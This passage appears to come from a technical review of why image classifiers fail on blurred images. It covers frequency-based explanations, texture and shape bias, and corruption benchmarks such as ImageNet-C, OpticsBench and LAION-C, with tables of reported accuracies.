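These networks were trained on filtered images, so their scores measure how much usable signal each part of the spectrum holds, and are only weak evidence of which part an ordinary network uses. They do show that an ordinary network could rely on different parts. Nothing in standard training favours signals that survive a change of camera over signals that don't, and Yin and colleagues think this may be the simplest explanation for poor robustness. They cite an extreme case in which the position of a single pixel in images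 of handwritten digits revealed the label, and networks trained on those images did poorly once the experimenters removed the pixel. Fine detail is a more legitimate clue than a planted pixel because it belongs to the object, but a badly focused lens also removes it.

### Fourier heat maps

A Fourier heat map records how often a trained network errs when someone adds stripes of one frequency and direction to the test images. For each position (i, j) on the frequency grid, Yin and colleagues build a striped pattern U(i, j), scaled so that its squared pixel values sum to one, and add it to a test image X:

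perturbed X = X + r · v · U(i, j).

Here r is randomly +1 or −1, and v sets the strength of the stripes. The colour of each cell (i, j) in the map shows the network's error rate on many images perturbed this way.

They used v = 4 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and v = 15.7 for ImageNet. These values change a typical pixel by roughly 32 and 18 grey levels out of 255, respectively, so the stripes are visible but the object usually is too.

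The centre of the map stands for the lowest frequencies and the edges for the highest. For a network with ordinary training, error is low only in a small patch at the centre. Adding random noise to the training images extends the low-error region far outwards, at the price of somewhat higher error at the very lowest frequencies. (Adversarial training has a similar effect.)

Heat maps are indirect evidence about blur, because they measure the response to *added* stripes, whereas blur weakens patterns already in the picture. High error in a cell means that the network's output is sensitive to that frequency, but the network may not need the frequency to classify the image correctly. Testing whether it does requires removing frequencies from the image.

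### The filter test

To sort corruptions by frequency, Yin and colleagues compute what fraction of the change to an image is high-frequency. With C(X) for the corrupted image and H for a high-pass filter,

high-frequency share = ‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared pixel values. They average this over all validation images and all five severities.

The share depends on the photographs as well as on the corruption. In a picture that combines the broad and fine stripes from the earlier worked example at equal contrast, Gaussian blur with σ = 2 removes 18% of the broad stripes' contrast and 99% of the fine stripes'. If H passes only the fine stripes, the share is 0.99² / (0.18² + 0.99²), or 97%. It falls to 23% if the fine stripes begin with a tenth of the broad stripes' contrast. Natural photographs have weak high frequencies, which is why Yin and colleagues use "high"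 and "low" only as relative terms. Their H also lets through a wide range of frequencies, keeping 27 of the 32 rows and columns of the CIFAR-10 grid.

The experiment used a fixed filter in front of the network during both training and testing. The low-pass filter kept a 15-by-15 square of CIFAR-10's 32-by-32 frequency grid, a little over a fifth of the frequencies. The high-pass filter kept 31 of the 32 rows and columns, but the few frequencies it removed include the strongest ones in natural images. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 test set, averaged over corruption severities.

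| Test images | No filter | Low-pass | High-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 89.3 | 64.5 |
| Defocus | 84.6 | 90.6 | 74.9 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 87.7 | 47.4 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 86.1 | 72.1 |
| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 89.9 | 65.1 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 81.9 | 88.1 |

Accuracy on Gaussian blur rose by almost 17 points with the low-pass filter, even though the filter removed more information from each blurred image. Missing information therefore can't explain the difference. The architecture behind the filter was also the same, but the network had learned to use a different set of frequencies.

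Accuracy fell by about 4 points on clean images and 8 on fog, which mostly alters low frequencies. On ImageNet-C, which applies the same kinds of corruption to ImageNet, a low-pass filter raised accuracy on glass blur from 41.9% to 60.0% and on defocus blur from 50.2% to 58.0%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 76.2% to 70.8%.

This is good evidence about the cause of the failure, but weak evidence of generalisation to unseen blur, because a low-pass filter is itself a kind of blur. The network that received the filter's output had effectively trained only on blurred images.

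### Changing the reliance without filtering the images

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, avoided this problem by leaving the training images unfiltered and altering the training objective. They first compute the input gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how fast the loss would change if that pixel changed slightly. They take its Fourier transform and work out P(k), the proportion of its power at distance k from the lowest frequency. To push a network towards low frequencies they add a penalty to the usual loss:

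loss = cross-entropy + λ · Σ P(k), summed over k > N/6,

where N is the width of the image in pixels and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

They then removed all frequencies beyond a radius of 5 from the CIFAR-10 test images. A standard ResNet-50 scored 18.6% on these images, and one trained with the penalty scored 78.3%. The penalty lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.9% to 87.1%. Three other architectures scored between 16% and 24% after standard training and 67% to 69% with the penalty, so the result doesn't depend on one design.

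The test suited the method rather well. For a 32-pixel image N/6 is 5.3, so the filter deleted almost exactly the frequencies that the penalty had discouraged. Ordinary blur is a fairer trial. Krishnamachari and colleagues ran one on 25 ImageNet classes at severity 2, with these accuracies in per cent at λ = 1:

| Test images | Standard | Pushed towards low frequencies | Pushed towards high frequencies |
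|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.6 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| Defocus | 59.2 | 71.5 | 56.3 |
| Glass blur | 68.8 | 77.6 | 65.0 |
| Motion blur | 71.4 | 76.6 | 67.6 |
| Zoom blur | 69.8 | 76.4 | 63.9 |

The gains are smaller than on the filtered images, but they cover all four blurs, and accuracy on clean photographs falls by less than a point. However, with the penalty at half strength, the network pushed towards high frequencies did about as well on blur as the standard one, which fits the explanation less well. A different penalty, which spread the network's sensitivity over many frequencies, raised accuracy on clean images (to 88.5%) and on all four blurs. Low frequencies may therefore matter less than having other information to use when blur removes the fine detail.

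The frequencies a network relies on also depend on its training data. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that standard networks were most sensitive to high frequencies when trained on CIFAR-10, to middle frequencies when trained on ImageNet, and to low frequencies when trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Architecture has some influence too, but it doesn't fully determine which frequencies a network relies on.

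### From the first layer to the last

To find where blur disrupts VGG-16, Dodge and Karam ran sharp and blurred versions of a photograph of a Persian cat through the network and compared the filter outputs. The outputs differed only slightly in the first convolutional layer but a great deal in the last of the thirteen. Random noise changed the outputs noticeably in the first layer, because it triggered many of that layer's filters at once.

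This comparison covers a single image, judged by eye. Some of the pattern was inevitable, since a network that changes its answer must produce different outputs somewhere near the end. It is less obvious how a small early difference grows.

One explanation is the non-linear steps between layers. Convolution only strengthens or weakens patterns already present, so a stack of convolutions without non-linear steps could never turn fine detail into a coarse signal. *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks* (Karantzas, Besier and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the effect of non-linearity by squaring the sum of two waves with frequencies f and g, which creates new waves at 2f, 2g, f + g and f − g.

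Suppose an image contains fine stripes at 0.25 and 0.20 cycles per pixel. Squaring the pixel values produces, among other patterns, broad stripes at 0.05 cycles per pixel, with a strength proportional to the product of the two originals. Blurring the image first with σ = 2 leaves 0.7% of the first set of fine stripes and about 4% of the second, so the broad stripes produced by squaring fall to roughly 0.03% of their former strength. Broad stripes already in the image would keep 82%. Networks usually replace negative values with zero rather than squaring, but this also mixes frequencies. A late layer can therefore lose a coarse signal that earlier layers had built from fine detail.

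### Texture or local shape?

Dodge and Karam suggested in 2016 that blur might harm performance by removing textures. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that these networks mainly use texture. They combined the shape of one object with the surface of another and recorded whether the answer matched the shape or the texture. Shown a cat with elephant skin, a ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. Networks trained on ImageNet were strongly biased towards texture in these tests, unlike people. When Geirhos and Michaelis trained the same architecture on a stylised version of ImageNet, it learned to use shape instead, which again points to training as the cause.

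Karantzas and colleagues reached a similar view with a different method. They trained a small network on five ImageNet classes, froze it, and then searched each image for the fewest frequencies that would preserve the network's loss. Images rebuilt from these very few frequencies looked like patches of texture with no recognisable object, but the network performed as well as before. When they removed only those frequencies, the objects remained recognisable but performance fell by about 45%. However, the search used each image's correct label, so the choice of frequencies may itself contain information about the label.

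Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the cat-and-elephant test. In the test images, the texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more area than the shape, and the "texture" also included colour and bits of outline. People in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

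Their alternative is to weaken one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges. They suppressed global shape by cutting each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

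| Suppressed cue | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 97.9 | 79.5 | 86.7 |
| Global shape | 96.5 | 83.2 | 94.3 |
| Local shape | 76.3 | 27.6 | 61.8 |

The older style of ResNet-50 depended far more on local shape (edges, corners, small parts) than on texture. Burgert and colleagues mostly picked images that a ResNet-50 already classified with high confidence, so these figures may make the networks look better than they are, but the gap between 79.5 and 27.6 is large.

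Local shape, like texture, is fine detail, so Gaussian blur damages both. Burgert and colleagues measured what several filters do to 800 ImageNet photographs, with the originals scoring 1 for both texture and shape. A Gaussian blur with σ = 2 reduced the texture score to 0.35 and the shape score to 0.66, while the bilateral filter reduced them to 0.52 and 0.80. The frequency account of why networks fail on blurred images can therefore be right whichever cue a network prefers.

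The texture hypothesis is less successful as a guide to remedies. It implies that a network that relies more on shape should cope better with blur, but *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) found that such a network was only slightly more accurate. The study used an 18-layer ResNet on 20 ImageNet classes and trained one version partly on edge maps, which are outline drawings that software extracts from the photographs. On 100 images with conflicting shape and texture cues, this version followed shape 46 times, compared with 11 for the ordinary network. Under Gaussian blur, its accuracy was 44.5%, compared with 43.0% for the ordinary network.

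Training on stylised photographs produced less shape bias than training on edge maps (34 out of 100) but much higher average accuracy over fifteen corruptions, 77.6% against 62.0%. The most accurate version, at 79.0%, trained on a blend of photographs and stylised edges and followed shape only 22 times out of 100. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes the network robust and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. They also report that readjusting only the normalisation layers on blurred images, without changing any filters, raised the ordinary network's accuracy to 77.3%. Its filters evidently already responded to features that survive blur, but its later layers gave those features little weight.

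### Networks that blur barely affects

In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that ResNet-50 was nearly as accurate under mild Gaussian blur (severity 1) as on clean images, even on texture-based tasks, which blur might be expected to affect most. They trained networks to recognise tissue types, fabrics and ground surfaces, among other things, where the class depends on repetitive fine patterns spread across the image.

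To find out why, Şirin and colleagues split the images into components, from coarsest to finest, using the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform. They then removed one component at a time from the test images and measured its contribution as the fall in accuracy. A handful of the coarsest components accounted for most of the fall. The very coarsest contributed 28% on ground surfaces and 24% on tissue. They attribute these components to background features such as shading and camera effects. Mild blur barely changes these components, but fog alters them heavily, and accuracy under fog fell by as much as 70%.

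The networks weren't using the best features available. When Şirin and colleagues deleted the coarsest components from both training and test images and retrained the networks, accuracy on ordinary test images rose by up to 10%. On ground surfaces, deleting four components raised it from 69% to 77%, averaged over six training settings. Accuracy under fog improved by up to 40%. Accuracy on blurred images rose in some cases and fell in others. The retrained networks used finer features, which suited the task better but are also the ones that blur damages.

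To explain why a network would rely on worse evidence, Şirin and colleagues point to theoretical work on gradient starvation. A simple feature that lines up consistently with the labels produces large, steady weight updates, so the network learns it first. Once the network can predict most of the training labels from that feature, little error remains to drive the learning of subtler ones.

High accuracy under blur can thus be a sign of a poor classifier that relies on the lighting instead of the tissue. The subject matter alone doesn't determine the outcome either. The prostate-tissue networks described earlier fell to chance level under blur, although that blur was much stronger.

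Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) found in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* that both convolutional networks and transformers trained on ImageNet rely heavily on specific frequency patterns, mostly ones that match textures. This reliance is associated with good accuracy on shifted test sets that keep the texture, but it hinders generalisation to renditions, which show the same objects in other visual styles. Blur also removes texture, so this reliance should reduce accuracy on blurred images too.

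### What the account implies for sharpening

None of these frequency experiments included sharpened images, but the definition of the high-frequency share implies that blurring and unsharp masking with the same kernel have exactly the same share, as long as no pixel value goes beyond black or white. Blurring changes an image by (blurred x − x), and unsharp masking changes it by a · (x − blurred x), which is the same pattern with its sign reversed and its size multiplied by a. Both the sign and the factor a cancel in the ratio that defines the share.

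A network that depends on fine detail should lose accuracy on both blurred and sharpened images, and a low-pass filter at the input should help with both. Retraining should help more with sharpening, which amplifies detail without erasing it. A network trained on sharpened images should recover nearly all its accuracy, except where clipping has destroyed information.

The earlier results for the prostate networks and the blood-cell classifier are compatible with this explanation but don't test it, because nobody measured which frequencies those classifiers used. A network might also tolerate sharpening better than blurring, because exaggerated fur is still evidence of a cat, while blurring removes that evidence. The share cannot capture this asymmetry.

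### Where the frequency account fails

Robustness to a corruption depends on more than its frequency content, because training on noise with the same spectrum does not always protect against it. Yin and colleagues generated random noise whose typical strength at each frequency matched the change that simulated fog makes to CIFAR-10 images, and added it during training. Accuracy on the simulated fog itself went down at every severity.

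| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Training with fog-like noise | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

The training had worked in a narrow sense, since the network's heat map showed that it was more resistant to added low-frequency stripes. Yin and colleagues suggest that low frequencies are a special case because natural images hold most of their content there. A network can learn to ignore high frequencies with fairly little loss, but it loses too much if it ignores low ones.

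A second explanation is that a spectrum gives the strength of each wave but leaves out how the waves line up with one another or with the objects in the picture. Fog, for example, reduces contrast across a scene in an organised way, unlike random noise with the same spectrum.

Training on noisy images does not reliably prepare a network for blur, because noise adds patterns to an image while blur only weakens existing ones. Yin and colleagues found that training with random noise raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under Gaussian blur from 72.7% to 79.1% but lowered it under motion blur from 80.8% to 77.2%. Krishnamachari and colleagues found a much larger drop on 25 ImageNet classes, from 59.2% to 38.8% under defocus blur. A network can evidently learn to ignore high-frequency noise and still need the high-frequency detail that defocus removes.

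## How generalisation across blur is tested

Testing whether a classifier generalises to blur requires labelled blurred images, a score that combines results from several kinds of blur, and some knowledge of what was in the classifier's training images. Most studies take the images and the score from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019 along with CIFAR-10-C, a smaller version for CIFAR-10. Finding out what was in the training images is harder, especially now that many developers train on images from across the web.

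### ImageNet-C and its training rule

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs at five severities each, which gives 75 altered copies of the set. Three are kinds of noise and four are blurs (defocus, glass, motion and zoom). The other eight are snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Under the benchmark's rules, researchers should not train networks on the test corruptions, because they would then overestimate how robust the networks are. Anyone who does so should disclose it. Cropping, mirroring and other distortions such as uniform noise are allowed in training. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for tuning methods, including Gaussian blur.

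The spare Gaussian blur leaves a gap in the rule. As described earlier, VGG-16 was about equally accurate under a defocus disk and a Gaussian of the same width. A researcher who tunes a method on Gaussian blur has followed the rule, but defocus blur is then hardly a new kind of distortion for that method.

Neither the 15 main corruptions in ImageNet-C nor its extra ones include sharpening, so a network could score very well on it and still fail on sharpened images, as the prostate-tissue networks did. The images are also saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, which adds slight compression damage to every blurred image. Yin and colleagues avoided this by corrupting the ImageNet photographs in memory, just before feeding them to the network.

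### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, and Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, the eight-layer network from the early blur experiments. Let E(f, c, s) be the top-1 error of network f under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

CE(f, c) = Σ E(f, c, s) / Σ E(AlexNet, c, s),

with both sums running over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

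ResNet-50 has a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7. It misclassifies 23.9% of clean photographs, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet, or 55% as many. Its corruption errors, which are also percentages of AlexNet's errors, are 75 for defocus, 78 for motion, 80 for zoom and 89 for glass blur, so its relative lead over the far older network is much smaller on blurred images.

A second score measures only the decline from clean images:

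relative CE(f, c) = Σ [E(f, c, s) − E(f, clean)] / Σ [E(AlexNet, c, s) − E(AlexNet, clean)].

Averaging over the corruptions gives ResNet-50 a relative mCE of 105.0, meaning that it loses slightly more accuracy than AlexNet does. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that newer networks had a lower mCE mostly because they were more accurate in general, and that robustness itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet. Some later designs improved on both scores. ResNeXt-50, whose clean error of 22.9% is close to ResNet-50's, has an mCE of 68.2 and a relative mCE of 88.6.

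Relative mCE is misleading unless the clean error is reported with it. A network that mislabels 90% of clean images and 91% of blurred ones has a relative error close to zero because its accuracy barely drops.

### How mCE can reverse a ranking

Yin and colleagues compared a standard CIFAR-10 network with an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network had higher average accuracy over 15 corruptions (81% against 77%) but a worse mCE (108 against 100). The standard network scores exactly 100 because it replaced AlexNet as the baseline in this comparison.

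The table shows how this happens. Errors are percentages, averaged over the five severities.

| Test images | Standard network | Adversarially trained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.07 | 12.95 | 2.55 |
| Fog | 10.03 | 27.37 | 2.73 |
| Glass blur | 43.23 | 19.83 | 0.46 |
| Average of all 15 | 22.72 | 19.05 | 1.08 |

The last ratio, the mCE, is the average of the 15 ratios, not 19.05 divided by 22.72, which would be 0.84. Under glass blur, the adversarially trained network's error is 23.4 points lower than the standard network's, which gives a ratio of 0.46. Under changed brightness its error is only 7.9 points higher, but the standard network makes so few errors there that the ratio is 2.55. A ratio can fall below 1 by at most 1, but it can rise above 1 by much more when the standard network's error is small. Without brightness and fog, the other 13 ratios average 0.84, and the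 adversarially trained network does better than the standard one.

The effect is milder on ImageNet-C. AlexNet already mislabels 43.5% of clean images, so a ratio can hardly exceed 2.3.

Which average is better depends on the purpose. Mean accuracy counts every misclassified image equally, while mCE measures proportional changes from a baseline. Both give every corruption equal weight, however often it occurs in practice. For someone interested in blur, the blur results themselves are more useful than either average. The ratios for the five blurs in this experiment average 0.82.

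Scores from different papers may not be comparable. Yin and colleagues, for example, changed the baseline and replaced frost and Gaussian noise with Gaussian blur and speckle noise. Blurs therefore make up a third of their corruptions, compared with just over a quarter in ImageNet-C.

### Synthetic blur and real blur

All of this blur is produced by software. Taori and colleagues (2020) questioned whether gains on such images carry over to naturally occurring shifts. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) disputes their claim and reports that it was based on ImageNetV2, a second test set that other researchers had collected in much the same way as the original. Networks are less accurate on ImageNetV2, and data augmentation did little to close the gap. But ImageNetV2 does not consist of blurred images, so this result is weak evidence about blur.

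For a more direct test, Hendrycks and colleagues collected Real Blurry Images, a set of 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, by searching the photo-sharing site Flickr for class names together with the word "blurry". They compared a ResNet-50's error rate on this set with its average error rate on the four ImageNet-C blurs, after various kinds of training. These included AugMix, which combines simple operations such as shifting the picture, and DeepAugment, which distorts pictures by passing them through a second network with altered weights.

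| Training | Error on synthetic blur (%) | Error on real blur (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65 | 58.7 |
| With speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 |
| With ten times more labelled images | 59 | 54.8 |
| With DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
| With AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 |

Every method that helped on synthetic blur also helped on real blur, and the same combination worked best on both. Hendrycks and colleagues call the wider set of results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which is right about the direction of the effect but overstates its size. The best combination reduced error by 20 points on synthetic blur and only 7 on real blur, so a prediction based on ImageNet-C would have overestimated the benefit for real photographs almost threefold.

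With 1,000 photographs, each error rate on real blur is also uncertain by about 3 points either way. Comparisons between networks on the same photographs are somewhat more precise, but the three figures between 54 and 55 are still too close to rank. The set has no sharp versions of the same scenes, so it can't show how much of the 58.7% error is due to blur. It probably leaves out mild blur too, since people seldom describe a slightly soft photograph as blurry.

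Taori and colleagues' doubts are better supported for other shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of business from North American shop fronts and tested them on French ones. The standard network's error rose from 27.2% to 56.7%, and AugMix reduced it only to 55.4%.

#### Kernels from lens optics

Another way to make blur more realistic is to keep the software and improve the physics. Müller and colleagues did this in OpticsBench, the benchmark behind their finding that accuracy under lens errors differs from accuracy under disk-shaped blur. Light from a point should leave a perfect lens as a spherical wave that converges on one spot. They describe a lens error by W, the wave's deviation from that sphere at each place in the lens opening, and build it from standard shapes called Zernike polynomials:

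W = λ · Σ A(n) · Z(n),

where λ is the wavelength and the coefficient A(n) sets how much of shape Z(n) is present. One shape produces coma, another astigmatism, and so on. A Fourier transform over the lens opening then converts the deviation into a blur kernel. The calculation is separate for red, green and blue, so these kernels can leave coloured fringes, which ImageNet-C's disks cannot.

Kernels must blur by the same amount to be compared fairly. For each of the five severities, Müller and colleagues adjusted the coefficients in steps of a tenth of a wavelength until the kernel matched ImageNet-C's defocus disk on several measures, including the spatial frequency at which half the contrast remains. The match is approximate, but most of the remaining difference in accuracy should come from the kernel's shape and colour.

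Müller and colleagues tested 70 networks on images blurred with different kernels. Under the strongest astigmatism, a standard ResNet-50 lost almost 65 points of accuracy, and one trained with DeepAugment lost 52. The networks' ranking also changed from kernel to kernel, so the best network for disk blur may not be the best for a lens with coma. When they trained networks on their lens kernels, accuracy improved least on disk blur, the only test kernel left out of training.

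OpticsBench is still a simulation. It tests lens errors one at a time, whereas a real lens combines several, and it applies a single kernel to the whole image. Müller and colleagues add that the strongest kernels are larger than a real lens would produce across a full image, although a distant pedestrian only tens of pixels tall could be blurred that severely.

### What counts as unseen blur

Yin and colleagues followed the usual definition of an unseen corruption exactly. For each corruption and severity, they trained a CIFAR-10 network on the other corruptions at the same severity, then tested it on the one left out. They omitted motion blur and snow throughout because of a software problem. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

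| Blur left out of training | Standard network | Trained on the other corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus | 84.6 | 95.0 |
| Gaussian | 72.7 | 94.5 |
| Zoom | 80.5 | 94.1 |
| Glass | 56.8 | 85.0 |

These networks averaged 95.5% on clean images, so defocus, Gaussian and zoom blur barely lowered their accuracy, though glass blur remained harder. Each network was tested on a type of blur it had not trained on. But the network tested on defocus had trained on Gaussian, glass and zoom blur of matching strength, so defocus was "unseen" only in the sense that the exact kernel was new.

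#### Measuring overlap

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) propose a way to measure how close two corruptions are in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*. Let R(m, c) be the accuracy of network m under corruption c divided by its accuracy on clean images. They train three copies of a network: m0 on clean images only, m1 with corruption c1 added, and m2 with corruption c2 added. The overlap is

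½ · { [R(m1, c2) − R(m0, c2)] / [R(m2, c2) − R(m0, c2)] + [R(m2, c1) − R(m0, c1)] / [R(m1, c1) − R(m0, c1)] },

or zero if this comes out negative. Each fraction is the benefit of training on the *other* corruption as a share of the benefit of training on the tested corruption itself.

Suppose a standard network keeps 50% of its clean accuracy under both defocus blur and motion blur. Training on defocus blur raises this to 90% under defocus and 70% under motion, while training on motion blur raises it to 90% under motion and 60% under defocus. Under motion blur, defocus training gains 20 points compared with 40 for motion training, a fraction of 0.5. Under defocus blur, motion training gains 10 points compared with 40 for defocus training, a fraction of 0.25. The overlap is the average of the two fractions, 0.375.

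Laugros and colleagues calculated this for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using 100 ImageNet classes and two architectures. The two architectures gave very similar results. Corruptions that damage texture (the blurs, the noises, pixelation and JPEG compression) overlapped significantly. Laugros and colleagues therefore consider ImageNet-C unbalanced, because a method that helps with one of these corruptions gets credit several times. For instance, DeepAugment cut the average corruption error from 81 to 59 on the noises, blurs and pixelation, but only from 73 to 63 on the other seven corruptions.

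They also found two corruptions that did not overlap with any in ImageNet-C. One covers the edges of the picture with a uniform border, and the other hides a random square. DeepAugment raised the corruption error from 53 to 60 for the border and from 63 to 72 for the square. Two of the other three methods they tested also raised both errors, and the exception was AugMix. A method can therefore have a good mCE and still perform worse on quite ordinary damage.

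Because the score averages two directions, it can hide a difference between them. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that training on noise lowered accuracy under defocus by about 20 points. A noise and a blur could still have a positive overlap if training on the blur helped enough with the noise. The two fractions are more useful separately for deciding whether a blur is really unseen.

#### Removing operations from augmentation

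Data augmentation can also make training overlap with the test unintentionally. AutoAugment is a learned mixture of image transformations that its developers tuned for accuracy on clean images. Before testing it on CIFAR-10-C, Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations because both appear in the benchmark. The network trained with the remaining operations still had the lowest mCE of the four they compared, 64.

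Operations that change sharpness need the same treatment, although no test corruption is called "sharpness". The unsharp-masking formula is x + a · (x − blurred x). A negative a moves the image towards its blurred copy, and a = −1 gives exactly that copy. An operation that randomly raises and lowers sharpness therefore puts blur into the training set. Yin and colleagues name only brightness and contrast as operations they removed.

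Hendrycks and colleagues describe the operations in AugMix and DeepAugment as disjoint from ImageNet-C's corruptions. For DeepAugment, this is hard to judge from a list of operations. DeepAugment passes photographs through networks built to compress images or increase their resolution, and one of the random changes it makes inside those networks is convolution, the operation that produces blur. If some of the resulting images are blurred, the classifier has been trained on blur even though no blur operation is listed.

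### LAION-C and training data from the web

Researchers who train on ImageNet can assume that blurred photographs are rare in the training set. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that this assumption no longer holds for models trained on web-scale collections such as LAION-400M, which contains about 400 million captioned pictures. When they searched the collection for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, they easily found pictures with similar damage, including blur. A high score on ImageNet-C might therefore mean that a model generalises well, or only that its training images included blurred ones. They also cite Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, who found that some augmentation methods did well on ImageNet-C because the augmentations resembled its corruptions.

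Li and colleagues built LAION-C to test classifiers on distortions too strange to be common on the web. It applies six distortions, each at five strengths, to ImageNet validation photographs. To make comparison with people practical, they merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, with 273 photographs each. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five strengths. Random guessing would score about 6%. EVA-G, a large vision transformer, had the highest overall score in the published results.

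| Distortion | What it does | EVA-G | ResNet-50 | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 48.8 | 28.0 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Glitched | Shifts strips of the image and its colour channels | 70.8 | 20.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short coloured lines | 53.6 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with squares, circles and stars | 81.0 | 21.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
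| Stickers | Covers it with patches of other photographs | 53.4 | 7.0 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares | 97.2 | 23.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Average | | 67.5 | 19.9 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

Two multimodal language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged 54.1% and 50.2% on a sample of the images. The human results came from nineteen students, who looked at each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons.

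The "best person" is probably a composite of several students, since each seems to have judged only two of the six distortions. EVA-G still scores 12 points higher than the "best person" on average. It leads on the shapes, the stickers and the checkerboard, but trails the best people by 2 to 9 points on the other three distortions. Li and colleagues see a shift from people outperforming models to the best models matching or beating people.

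#### How much of the damage was already in training?

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further than ImageNet-C from the web images in LAION. The first is their search. The second is that models are less accurate on LAION-C, with accuracies spread over a much wider range. The third is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two collections of images by the statistics of the features that a network extracts from them. This distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

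None of this measures how much the blurred web images matter. A search shows that such pictures exist, but not how common they are or whether a model learned anything useful from them. The difficulty of a distortion is also ambiguous evidence, because a distortion can be hard simply because it destroys information. The stickers, for example, cover 66% of the object at the mildest strength and 92% at the strongest. The distance figures apply to each benchmark as a whole and don't separate blur from snow or noise. Li and colleagues' claim that adding blur "can no longer be considered a distribution shift" is therefore too strong. Web images probably make the shift smaller, but this study didn't measure by how much.

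The LAION-C results suggest that exposure doesn't fully explain good scores. Across 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the two benchmarks had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.66, meaning they ranked about 83% of model pairs in the same order. Models that handle blur and noise well therefore tend to handle unfamiliar distortions such as checkerboards well too, and exposure to blurred photographs from the web is unlikely to explain that.

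#### Can strange distortions stand in for new blur?

LAION-C contains no blur, and a model's accuracy on its sticker images is at best indirect evidence of its accuracy on images from an unfamiliar lens. Li and colleagues deliberately chose novel distortions over realistic ones. They accept that truly new corruptions may have to be highly artificial, and they treat the benchmark as a proxy for unforeseen problems in general.

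A high score may also depend on clues that have little to do with the object. At the higher strengths, the stickers hide almost all of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models answer from the background still visible. The models' mistakes agreed only modestly with people's. Using the background is fine if it is a reliable guide, but a model that does so could outscore people without being better at recognising the object itself.

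LAION-C will remain an out-of-distribution test only as long as developers keep it out of training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned one large vision transformer on 336,000 distorted training images to check that the task was possible. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. These gains show that the distorted images still contain enough information to be recognised. They also show how quickly LAION-C would stop being out-of-distribution if similar images spread across the web and into training data.

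A cleaner experiment for blur would train two identical models on web images, with the blurred pictures removed from one training set, and test both on the same blurred photographs.

### Predicting accuracy from image quality

Removing blurred pictures from hundreds of millions of images would require an automatic measure of quality. Such measures exist, but their designers mostly calibrated them to human opinions of how good a picture looks. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2025) examines whether they also predict classifier accuracy. If they did, a hospital or a car maker could estimate how hard its images were to classify without labelling them.

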